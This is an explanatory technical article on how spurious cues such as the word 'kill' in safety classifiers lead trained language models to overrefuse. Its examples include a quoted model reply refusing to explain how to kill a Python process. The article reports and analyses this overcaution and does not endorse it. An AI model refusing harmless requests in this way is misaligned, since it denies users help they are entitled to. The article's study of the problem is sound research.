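# How spurious features in safety classifiers pass into reward models and cause overrefusal

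## Safety classifiers, reward models and overrefusal

Overrefusal occurs when a language model declines a harmless request that it should have answered. For example, a programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program that has hung, and the model should reply with a command or two. Some widely used models have responded to questions like this with an apology or a short lecture about harm.

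Automated harm classifiers are one suspected source of overrefusal. Developers leave much of the judging in training to them because human reviewers cannot read every prompt and answer in a modern training run. If a classifier responds more to the word "kill" than to the user's intent, a model trained on its output may learn to do the same. How much overrefusal arises this way is hard to tell, because at least two other mechanisms could produce the same refusals.

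### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. Many current guards are language models fine-tuned for this task. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one in detail. Its input is a block of text containing instructions, a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation to judge. It outputs a few lines of text that give a severity label (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category such as "Violent" or "Copyright Violation" and, when the guard judges a response, whether that response is a refusal. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The guard should label the Python question "safe", but a guard that relies on the verb might label it "unsafe" and "Violent".

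*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a prompt asks for something harmful (prompt harmfulness) from whether the response is harmful (interaction safety). Prompt harmfulness is settled before any model replies, while interaction safety also depends on the model. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. The request is harmful whichever model receives it, but the interaction is harmful if the model lists the steps and not if it declines.

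For the Python question, a prompt classifier receives only seven words. A response classifier also receives the answer, and a list of terminal commands is good evidence that the subject is computing. But it usually receives the prompt too, so an alarming word there can still cause it to flag an ordinary answer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, treats flagging a response because of its prompt as a form of shortcut reasoning.

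### Reward models and the policy

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to train and use one. Developers first collect preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. They train the reward model to score the better response above the worse one. Then the policy, the language model that will eventually answer users, writes its own responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

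Suppose the policy writes two replies to the Python question, one with the right command and one with an apology. Training depends on the difference between their scores, so adding a constant to both would change nothing. If the apology scores higher, training makes apologies more likely for this prompt and, to some degree, for similar prompts.

The reward model's score is a proxy for what users want, and Lambert counts over-refusal among the signs that training has over-optimised a proxy. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs. A wrong label in a pair can harm the policy under either method.

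### What counts as overrefusal

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) contains a good answer to the running example: open a terminal, list the running processes, find the Python process by its name or number, and pass that number to the `kill` command. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reproduces a bad answer that includes the sentence "Killing a Python process is not something I can assist with."

Some replies fall between these two and are harder to classify. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sort replies to *XSTest*, their set of test prompts for "exaggerated safety", into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Any direct attempt at an answer, even a poor one, counts as full compliance. A reply that only offers alternatives counts as a full refusal, so a model that only recommends some reading on process management has refused. A partial refusal combines refusal and compliance,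 for example by declining to discuss killing and then giving the command anyway.

Borderline prompts are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. Röttger and colleagues contrast "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls such prompts "seemingly toxic" and uses almost the same example, noting that it contains the words "how to kill a python", which on their own would concern a snake. No sensible safety policy forbids answering the Python question, so refusing it is clearly overrefusal. If a guard might fairly label a request controversial, developers may disagree about whether refusing it is overrefusal or correct behaviour.

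An assistant's refusals can also have causes other than training. Lambert reprints a 2023 exchange in which Claude 2.1 told a user who wanted to kill all Python processes on a server that "I should not provide recommendations about harming processes or systems." He cautions that the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) also shapes such replies, and that many chat products run separate filters on prompts and responses. If a filter produced the refusal, it isn't evidence of what the policy has learned.

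### Where a classifier enters training

A classifier's verdict can reach the policy by three routes.

The simplest is filtering. In *STAR-S* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, a safety moderation model determines which examples go into fine-tuning. The filter keeps refusals of harmful queries and compliant replies to benign ones. If the moderation model misclassifies the Python question as harmful, the filter discards the correct answer and keeps the refusal. A verdict on the prompt is the same for both replies, so it can favour one only through a rule like this, which ties the verdict to the reply that the developer wants. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes a variant in which a guard model flags unsafe responses and the developers revise them instead of dropping them. A false alarm could then turn a good example into one that teaches the model to refuse.

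A classifier can also label preference pairs. For part of its training data, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) sampled four responses to each safety-related prompt and had a judge model score each one for safety from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If the judge gave the apology a 5 and the `kill` command a 2, the Python question would become a pair that teaches refusal. To counter length bias, the project discarded pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. This rule can also remove some mislabeled pairs, such as a one-line apology paired with a page of terminal commands.

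The third route is to score the policy's answers directly with the classifier during reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team tried a reward that is 1 if its guard labels both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. More often, the classifier's score is one of several terms in the reward, which is a form of reward shaping. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) uses the filter that will screen the finished model's output and gives lower rewards to outputs near the filter's boundary. An answer about killing computer processes could therefore lose reward even if the filter would narrowly allow it.

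The routes differ in how much the policy interacts with the classifier. A classifier used as a filter or labeller scores a fixed set of examples, whereas one used in the reward scores new responses as the policy generates them. The policy can therefore keep moving towards responses that get good scores from the classifier, including those that get them by mistake.

### Spurious features

A spurious feature correlates with a label in the training data but does not make the label true. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines relevant features as those the task's decision should be based on, and spurious correlations as those between the label and any other feature. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

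The running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in the photographs have water behind them, so a model can do well by using the background, but it then fails on a landbird in front of a lake. This correlation exists in nature, since waterbirds spend their time near water. Other correlations come only from how someone gathered the data, as when every waterbird photograph and no landbird photograph has a photographer's signature.

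Text has both sorts of cue. People who want help with violence do use violent words, so the link between "kill" and harm exists in the world. By contrast, *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) reports an artifact of the synthetic data used to train WildGuard, a widely used guard model, in which safe prompts are typically questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. In the Python question, "kill" pushes a classifier towards a harmful label and "How do I" pushes it towards a harmless one.

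A cue can be accurate on average and still be wrong for a given prompt. Suppose 1,000 prompts in a guard's training set contain "kill" and 900 of them are harmful. A guard that flags all 1,000 is right 90 per cent of the time, but it wrongly flags 100 harmless prompts, including all the programmers' questions. When a prompt contains both "kill" and "Python process", the chance of harm is close to zero. The guard could learn this distinction, but its training texts and labels don't explain what makes a text harmful, and the 100 errors are a tiny part of the average that training tries to reduce. The 90 per cent figure also applies only to this dataset. On a programming site, where people routinely write about killing processes, the same cue would be wrong nearly every time.

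### Three candidate causes

If a trained policy refuses the Python question, it may be relying on a shortcut inherited from a guard. In that case, the guard wrongly associated "kill" with harm, and the policy learned the same association from the guard's verdicts by one of the three routes.

The policy may instead be responding to a reward asymmetry, which can cause overrefusal even when no particular word is at fault. If the reward only checks for safety, a refusal always gets full marks, and an answer can do no better. With a perfect guard, a refusal and a correct answer to the Python question both earn 1, so the reward doesn't correct the policy if it drifts towards refusing. If the guard wrongly flags one answer in ten, answering earns 0.9 on average, while refusing still earns 1. The Qwen Team warns that a model trained for safety alone may learn to refuse every query.

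Or the policy may have made the mistake on its own. A policy-side shortcut is a spurious feature that the policy learns from correctly labelled refusal examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help to create a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. The policy should refuse, but the request also contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video", and training teaches the policy to associate those with refusal too. In Lu and colleagues' account of this spillover, training a model to refuse one prompt raises the chance that it refuses another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes the two internally. Correct refusals to questions about killing people might therefore be enough to make the policy refuse the Python question, with no classifier involved.

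All three causes would produce the same refusal here, so this refusal alone doesn't show which one is responsible. Across many prompts, though, they would produce different patterns of refusals. A useful way to test for these patterns is with counterfactual pairs, which are two texts that differ in one cue but not in harmfulness, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I stop a Python process?"

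| Cause | Harmless prompts the policy refuses | The "kill"/"stop" pair | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited shortcut | Those with the cues that the guard wrongly flags | Policy refuses only "kill", and the guard makes the same split | Retrain with a guard that lacks the error |
| Reward asymmetry | Many kinds, including prompts with no alarming cue | Policy treats both much alike | Reward helpful answers or penalise needless refusals, with the same guard |
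| Policy-side shortcut | Those that resemble the harmful prompts in its refusal examples | Policy refuses only "kill", but the guard passes both | Add harmless prompts in similar wording, with proper answers |

Real cases are likely to be less clear-cut than these patterns. The causes can combine. When refusing carries no penalty, even a slight bias in the guard against "kill" is enough to give refusal the higher expected reward on prompts that contain the word, and the result looks like a strong inherited shortcut. A guard and a policy may also start from the same base model or learn from the same harmful prompts, so both may mishandle "kill" even if neither got the error from the other. Although inheritance predicts matching errors, finding them falls well short of proving it.

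The idea that a guard's errors cause a model's refusals is therefore a hypothesis, and each step needs its own evidence. The guard has to rely on the cue. Its mistakes have to reach the training data or the reward often enough to matter, without a helpfulness score or some other signal cancelling them. The policy has to learn the cue from the guard's verdicts, not from the harmful prompts themselves. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. For example, a guard with a severe bias against the word "kill" would not affect a policy if developers only used the guard on text that never contained the word.

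## How a harm classifier learns the wrong cues

Which spurious features a guard picks up depends largely on how developers put its training examples together.

### How training data ties cues to labels

Language models write much of the training data for guards. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how developers listed keywords for each category of harm and told a model to use them, so that prompts about explosives had to contain words like "bomb" or "TNT". This varies the wording within each category, but it also ties those words to the harmful label. To offset this, the team generated pairs of prompts with similar wording and opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". That pair teaches a guard that "make" is harmless, but not that "bomb" can be, because "bomb" appears only in the harmful prompt. The guard would also need a harmless prompt containing "bomb",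 such as one about bath bombs.

The responses used to train a harm classifier can also teach it the wrong cues. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so developers get the harmful examples from other models. The Qwen Team used base models, which haven't been trained as assistants. A classifier could then do fairly well by recognizing each kind of model's style, without judging the content of the response.

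*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes three such correlations in data meant to protect AI agents from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. Phrases like "override system" are common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones. Attacks also tend to come at the end of the input, and tasks about logins and permissions appear mostly in attack scenarios. A legitimate request to validate a user's permissions can therefore look like an attack.

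The training objective may make the problem worse. Most guards learn to predict one word, the verdict. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reconstructed* that any rule that separates the two classes in the training data will satisfy this objective. To observe such rules, they revealed prompts to several guards a few words at a time and recorded the estimated probability of harm. One prompt, from XSTest, asked for a fictional character's credit card details. The estimate jumped when the phrase "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict. The jump alone is weak evidence of a spurious cue, since a partial prompt about credit cards is ambiguous. The effect of position is stronger evidence, because the complete request means the same thing either way.

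### Measuring keyword cues

Tasawong and colleagues looked for cue words with a statistic called local mutual information (LMI). For a word *w* and a label *y*, it is

LMI(*w*, *y*) = p(*w*, *y*) × log [ p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*) ]

The first factor is the share of all examples that contain the word and carry the label. The second compares the label's frequency among examples with the word to its frequency overall. A word scores highly if it is both common and predictive of the label.

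In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 prompts containing "kill" were harmful. If those prompts belong to a set of 10,000, half of them harmful, then p("kill", harmful) is 0.09, and the harmful share rises from 0.5 in the full set to 0.9 among prompts with the word. Using natural logarithms, the score of "kill" for the harmful label is 0.09 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.053. If 3,000 prompts in the set contain "How" and 2,400 of those are harmless, the score of "How" for the harmless label is 0.24 × log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.113. "How" is a less reliable sign than "kill" (80 per cent against 90), but it scores about twice as high because it occurs more often. A sinister word that appears in only ten prompts, all harmful, scores about 0.0007.

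This helps explain why the strongest cues in real data are ordinary words and punctuation. In WildGuard's training set, the five tokens most strongly tied to the safe label are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words tied to the harmful label include "Write", "Create" and "Generate". On average, safe-associated words make up 33 per cent of a harmless training prompt and under 10 per cent of a harmful one.

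A correlation in the data doesn't prove that the guard uses it. To test this, Tasawong and colleagues built meaningless prompts from random selections of the 100 words most strongly associated with harm. A guard should pass such prompts, but WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally rejected more of them as the number of words in each prompt grew. Prompts built from words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary did not have this effect. So the harm-associated words alone can trigger a harmful verdict. The test doesn't measure how much they affect the verdict on a normal sentence, where the rest of the prompt gives the guard more informative context.

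The paper also compared six guards on existing benchmarks. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags. The study took its harmless prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench, a large test of overrefusal.

| Guard | OR-Bench precision | OR-Bench recall | XSTest precision | XSTest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
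| ShieldGemma 9B | 52.7 | 59.7 | 77.9 | 86.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 72.5 | 81.8 | 95.7 | 77.0 |
| Aegis Permissive 7B | 43.6 | 89.9 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Aegis Defensive 7B | 38.6 | 98.0 | 70.1 | 89.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 39.9 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 91.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 46.1 | 94.2 | 83.0 | 92.5 |

WildGuard has the largest gap between benchmarks, with fewer than two false alarms for every 100 correct flags on XSTest and about 150 on OR-Bench. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Harmless XSTest prompts are mostly questions, and 29 per cent of their words are associated with the safe class, which is close to the training data. In harmless OR-Bench prompts, 15 per cent of words are associated with the safe class and 30 per cent with the harmful class.

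I find — no keyword count can be the whole explanation, though, because the same data contain two awkward cases.

In XSTest, 36 per cent of the words in harmful prompts are safe-associated, a higher share than in the harmless prompts. A classifier that relied only on keywords would label these harmful prompts harmless, but WildGuard caught 91.5 per cent of them. In WildGuard's own test set, the harmless prompts contain more harmful-associated words than safe-associated ones, yet its precision there is 92.6 per cent. Precision also depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, which differs between benchmarks. Keywords seem to influence the classifier's decisions but not determine them.

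The study covered only prompts, but a classifier used in training often judges responses. Lek and colleagues tested response judging by pairing each of 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. They had the guards judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It barely changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which have separate templates for judging prompts and responses. Some of the rise may be legitimate, since a harmful question can change what a short answer means, but its size suggests that an alarming prompt often causes guards to flag a safe response.

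### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

Refusal can also be a misleading cue when a guard judges responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets used to train guards for this task. WildGuardMix, the source of WildGuard's training data, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful.

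Refusal language tends to appear with harmless labels in the training data because developers collect refusals from models with safety training and harmful answers from models without it. Most refusals are harmless, but a response can contain both refusal language and harmful material. A classifier trained on almost no such responses may label them harmless because of the refusal language.

To test whether guards had learned this shortcut, the researchers measured how often refusal wording led a guard to pass a harmful response it otherwise caught. The average rate was 25 per cent across three guards trained on the audited datasets, and 5 per cent across two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. A control without refusal wording gave about 4 per cent in both groups, so the Aegis guards showed almost no effect specific to refusals.

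Aegis 2.0 differs in that its developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject, so its "safe" label covers more than refusals. This is a plausible reason for the gap between the groups, but the guards also differ in their base models and training methods, and nobody retrained one guard on both datasets to isolate the cause. Guards trained on Aegis data can still learn other shortcuts. NemoGuard, for example, was trained on data from Aegis 2.0 and still rejected bags of words.

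The audit also suggests how guards could learn to raise false alarms, although this shortcut alone appears to make them too lenient. Of the 10,635 responses in WildGuardMix that comply with a harmful prompt, 78 per cent are harmful. A guard could learn from this that when a prompt looks dangerous, a refusal is safe and any other answer is probably harmful. If it then misclassified the Python question as dangerous, it could label the apology safe and the answer with the `kill` command harmful. Feng and colleagues did not test harmless prompts in this way, so this remains an inference from the label counts.

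### False alarms in newer guards

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the prompts. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested guards on five ordinary datasets that should contain little or nothing harmful, and Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than one query in a thousand. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody had thoroughly checked the datasets for unsafe items. A developer who tested a guard only on such data would conclude that it had no problem with false alarms.

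Results are very different on borderline prompts. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guards on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as how to kill a mosquito. The smaller of two IBM Granite Guardian models wrongly flagged 72 per cent of them, WildGuard 23 per cent, and the largest Qwen3Guard model 20 per cent. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5 per cent, and the largest ShieldGemma model flagged 2 per cent.

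A low false-alarm rate can mean that a guard flags very little. The largest ShieldGemma model has an average F1 of only 36 on the paper's other benchmarks, compared with 85 for WildGuard (F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100). Another test used harmless prompts containing phrases typical of prompt injection. Granite Guardian's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8 per cent with one such phrase to 10.6 per cent with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5 per cent, or only four prompts.

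Guards from late 2026 still have this weakness. *SelfGuard* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks that combine images and text, had the lowest false-positive rates of the systems in its comparison, but it flagged 18 per cent of 218 harmless queries with safety-sensitive wording, the hardest of the three kinds of harmless input tested.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, flagging 9.1 per cent of the safe ones and missing 9.6 per cent of the unsafe ones. *TRACE* found far more false alarms than misses for ShieldGemma, which conflicts with the results from PHTest. Differences in prompts, templates or thresholds could explain the conflict, but neither paper establishes the cause. The labels in *TRACE* come from a majority vote of three language models. If those models rely on the same shortcut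 as the guards, the benchmark will count their shared mistakes as correct answers.

Evidence from paraphrases is mixed as well. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased responses and checked whether six guards changed their verdicts. In one example, two polite refusals with the same meaning received safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36 to 75 per cent of the responses that a guard had confidently classified as unsafe, but for less than 1 per cent of those that any guard had confidently classified as safe. In this experiment, rewording therefore mostly let harmful content through and seldom caused false alarms on responses confidently classified as safe.

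More recent guards seem less sensitive to paraphrase. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reworded English instructions for AI agents and found that paraphrase changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than a placebo did. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Pinneri and Louizos counted a response if any of its paraphrases changed the verdict, which becomes more likely with every paraphrase tried. Tone still had a modest effect. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered one guard's false-positive rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0. Because a paraphrase may leave the alarming word in place, a guard can be stable under rewording and still rely heavily on keywords.

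### When a false alarm is a policy disagreement

Some apparent false alarms reflect a difference in policy rather than an error. A guard may apply a stricter policy than the people who labelled the benchmark, so it flags prompts they considered safe.

The Qwen Team built its "controversial" label for such cases. The guard counts controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On prompts from Aegis, a dataset with a strict policy, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation dataset, the same model with the same weights does better in loose mode, with an F1 of 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. Someone who saw only the strict score on OpenAI's data might well blame shortcuts for a low score that is largely due to a difference in policy.

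WildGuard also fits the Aegis labels well but flags too much on OpenAI's. The disagreement is greater for prompts than for responses. The Qwen Team suggests that some datasets label borderline prompts safe on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others label them unsafe to block the risk before the model answers. *CourtGuard* (2026) reached a similar view by auditing labels from several benchmarks against one policy. Its researchers reversed some labels, but they stress that the reversals often reflect different assumptions rather than mistakes in the originals.

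Giving a safety classifier a new policy doesn't always make it follow that policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama Guard the moderation rules of the social network Bluesky. It often failed to flag rude posts and milder nudity, even though the rules defined both categories, while a general-purpose model from the same family followed the rules on rudeness. Llama Guard was apparently still applying the policy it was trained on.

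The "controversial" label is an imperfect measure of policy disagreement. The developers split the training data in half and trained a stricter and a looser model on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and items on which they disagreed became "controversial", without anyone having to judge whether reasonable policies would differ on them. A plainly harmless text could also get this label if a misleading word pushed it close to the decision boundary, even though the models' disagreement would then come from a learned shortcut and not from a difference in policy.

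Policy can't explain every flag, however. Lek and colleagues removed the items that PHTest marks as controversial before testing, and WildGuard still flagged 23 per cent of the rest. They ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which may account for part of its 20 per cent flag rate. No policy forbids a random string of words either. Counterfactual pairs are a more direct check. If a guard flags only the "kill" version of the Python question, it is reacting to the word, because a strict policy on the topic should apply to both versions.

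### Repairs to the classifier

Tasawong and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. They shuffle the words of a prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its keywords, and run the guard on the result. Then they subtract part of that output from the output for the original prompt:

corrected output = *f*(*X*) − α · λ · *f*(shuffled *X*)

Here *f* gives the guard's raw scores before they become probabilities, λ depends on how many associated keywords the prompt contains, and α sets the strength of the correction. Correcting at full strength for harmful-associated words raised WildGuard's average precision over six benchmarks from 69.2 to 75.0. It also lowered recall from 93.6 to 86.3, so the share of harmful prompts the guard missed more than doubled, from 6.4 to 13.7 per cent. Correcting for safe-associated words had the reverse effect, raising recall and lowering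 precision. The trade-off makes sense because violent words are some real evidence of harm, and subtracting their influence removes that evidence along with the spurious part. A medium strength gave the best F1, but the gain was small, from 79.6 for the uncorrected guard to 80.8.

Feng and colleagues searched for the attention heads and neurons (small components of the network) that carry the refusal shortcut, and permanently switched them off, leaving everything else unchanged. In seven guards, this removed between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of the components. The average rate of failures caused by refusal wording fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, and the guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before.

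This repair can worsen overrefusal because it increases false alarms, which the headline figures don't show. WildGuard's F1 hardly changed, but its recall rose, which is possible only if it also raised more false alarms. The published scores imply that false alarms among 1,406 harmless responses rose from 29 to 47 for WildGuard and from 79 to 168 for the smallest Llama Guard 3. Removing a cue for "safe" makes a guard more likely to flag responses in general, so a developer who wants fewer needless refusals should check false alarms separately.

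Consistency training has a similar drawback, in that it can make a guard less consistent on styles it wasn't trained on. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Using the average score as the target pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy, so they chose a target that leans towards caution in most cases. Verdict changes fell by roughly half or more in most of the guards, and accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by about 2.5 per cent on average. They then tested styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. The share of confidently safe responses that some paraphrase turned "unsafe" rose after training from 6.5 to 10.0 per cent for the larger Llama Guard, and from 18.9 to 26.9 per cent for the larger Granite Guardian.

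Other researchers have changed what the guard learns to predict. LLaDA-Guard, the model that Lek and colleagues built, hides parts of the text and tries to reconstruct them twice, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The verdict depends on which assumption makes the actual words more probable:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

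A positive score from LLaDA-Guard means "unsafe". Every word contributes to the score, so a single alarming phrase should affect it less. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12 per cent of the harmless PHTest prompts, fewer than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, and had the best average F1 of the 13 guards. It is less clear whether the new objective caused these results. When the researchers had the same model predict the verdict directly, F1 fell on every dataset they reported, but it fell by only 0.2 points on XSTest, and the comparison didn't include PHTest.

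*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes Arbiter, a guard that writes out the best case for an innocent reading of a prompt and the best case for a harmful one, then weighs them. For the Python question, the innocent case would mention that a process is a running program, and this context can then outweigh the word "kill". But training still rewards the guard for reaching the dataset's label, and one version learned from WildGuardMix, so it can still use the old correlations between words and labels. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a successor that weighs the two cases internally, without writing them out. It raised fewer false alarms than Arbiter on harmless prompts with alarming language, but still flagged 9 per cent of the harmless prompts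 in WildJailbreak, a test set that includes jailbreak-style requests.

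## How a classifier's error becomes a training signal

The effect of a guard's errors on the policy depends heavily on whether the guard filters examples, labels preference pairs or scores answers. In some pipelines a false alarm pushes the policy towards refusing, and in others it only removes a training example.

### Filtering

Suppose a developer collects 100 replies to harmless prompts containing "kill", and five of them are refusals. A guard mistakenly discards half of the answers and keeps every refusal. That leaves 47.5 answers on average and 5 refusals, so refusals now make up 9.5 per cent of the data. If the guard discards 90 per cent of the answers, the share is 34 per cent. In general, a filter that discards a share *a* of the answers and a share *b* of the refusals multiplies the odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers) by

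(1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

Fine-tuning then trains the policy to reproduce the new proportions. A guard that discards both kinds of reply at the same rate does not change the proportions, however many mistakes it makes.

The calculation also assumes that some of the candidates are refusals. If the developer has only proper answers to harmless prompts, false alarms just remove some of those answers. The policy then sees fewer answered harmless requests containing "kill" to offset the refusals it learns from harmful ones. A guard's error could therefore make the policy more likely to associate the word with refusal, even though the error doesn't directly train it to refuse.

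Nvidia's papers describe this use of a classifier. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model, the company gathered unsafe prompts from four datasets and balanced them with safe ones. It wrapped the unsafe prompts in instructions that elicit suitable refusals, such as a reply with a helpline for someone who mentions self-harm, and filtered the responses with a content-safety classifier. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds explicit response modes, in which the model may offer supportive resources, refuse with a short explanation, or answer only the harmless part of a request. A classifier again removes responses it flags as unsafe. Partial answers seem the most likely to be wrongly flagged, because they discuss the topic, which refusals mostly don't.

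The choice of guard may matter less than expected. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on safety data they generate themselves, replaced Meta's Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard as the filter and got nearly identical safety scores. The paper attributes its results to the way it steers the model towards refusal, not to any particular guard. This is some evidence that one guard's quirks don't have a large effect. But two guards could discard quite different harmless answers and still produce models that are equally safe on harmful prompts.

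### Preference labels

A reward model usually learns from pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If labellers prefer the answer to the apology in 90 per cent of similar pairs, the fit is best when the answer's score is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than the apology's.

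Now suppose that a careless labeller flips each label with probability *e*, whatever the pair contains. The answer wins either because the original label favoured it and survived, or because the label favoured the apology and got flipped. If P is the original probability, the new one is

(1 − *e*)P + *e*(1 − P) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)P

With P at 0.9 and *e* at 0.2, this gives 0.74. The answer's lead shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05 but stays positive. The new probability minus one half is (1 − 2*e*)(P − ½), which has the same sign as P − ½ whenever *e* is below one half. So random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, and with enough data the reward model still ranks the two responses correctly.

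An error tied to a cue, by contrast, can reverse a ranking. Suppose a labeller errs only on harmless prompts containing "kill", where it flips 80 per cent of the labels. On those prompts the same formula turns 0.9 into 0.26, and the reward model learns to score the apology about 1.05 higher than the answer. If such prompts make up 1 per cent of the data, this labeller has corrupted 0.8 per cent of all labels, whereas the careless one corrupted 20 per cent and left every ranking intact. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and collecting more data of the same kind only makes the reward model fit the wrong ranking more closely.

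The preference reverses only if the labeller is wrong on more than half of the prompts that contain the cue and the reward model learns the cue. A labeller that errs on 20 per cent of prompts containing "kill" only weakens the preference on those prompts.

In practice, false alarms are also lopsided, because a guard is far more likely to flag an answer than an apology. If it reverses a share *a* of the answer's wins and none of the apology's, the answer's win rate falls from P to (1 − *a*)P. With P at 0.9, reversing 45 per cent of the answer's wins puts the apology narrowly ahead. These errors can occur regardless of wording, so they produce a reward asymmetry rather than an inherited shortcut.

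Cleaning the data can remove the harmless errors and keep the harmful ones. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a two-part filter for preference pairs that uses a risk score *S*. It keeps a pair only if

|*S*(rejected) − *S*(preferred)| > τ_margin and *S*(preferred) < τ_winner

The thresholds require the two responses to differ clearly in risk and the preferred one to be safe enough. Suppose the scorer gives the apology a risk of 0.05 and the answer with the `kill` command a risk of 0.8. With a margin of 0.5 and a limit of 0.2, the pair passes both tests. The filter removes pairs with ambiguous scores, as its designers intended, but it cannot detect a confident mistake by the scorer.

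Other ways of building pairs limit the effect of a false alarm. For the safety part of its reward-model data, *Nemotron 3 Nano* pairs each safe prompt with an ordinary response, marked as preferred, and a deliberately produced refusal, marked as rejected. A classifier checks that the preferred response is safe. If it wrongly flags the answer to the Python question, the developers lose that candidate, but they have candidates from five models to choose from. The refusal stays on the rejected side, so the error can't reverse the pair. A wrong label on the prompt would do more harm. If the source dataset listed the Python question as unsafe, the developers would mark a refusal as preferred and look for a harmful answer to use as the rejected response.

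The reward model that Nvidia trains on this data is a language model that reasons about two responses and then writes out scores, rather than one that uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Training penalises it by the absolute distance between its scores and the labelled ones, so its best guess is the median label. When labels flip between two values, the median changes only if more than half of them are wrong, so the argument about noise and cues still applies.

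The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) largely avoids harm classifiers at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a preference set of 200,000 prompts for the reasoning version of its model, including 11,881 safety prompts from three datasets. The preferred response always comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model, on the assumption that the larger model is generally better, so no harm classifier ranks the two. But if the larger model refuses harmless "kill" prompts more often than the smaller one, the pairs will still teach refusal.

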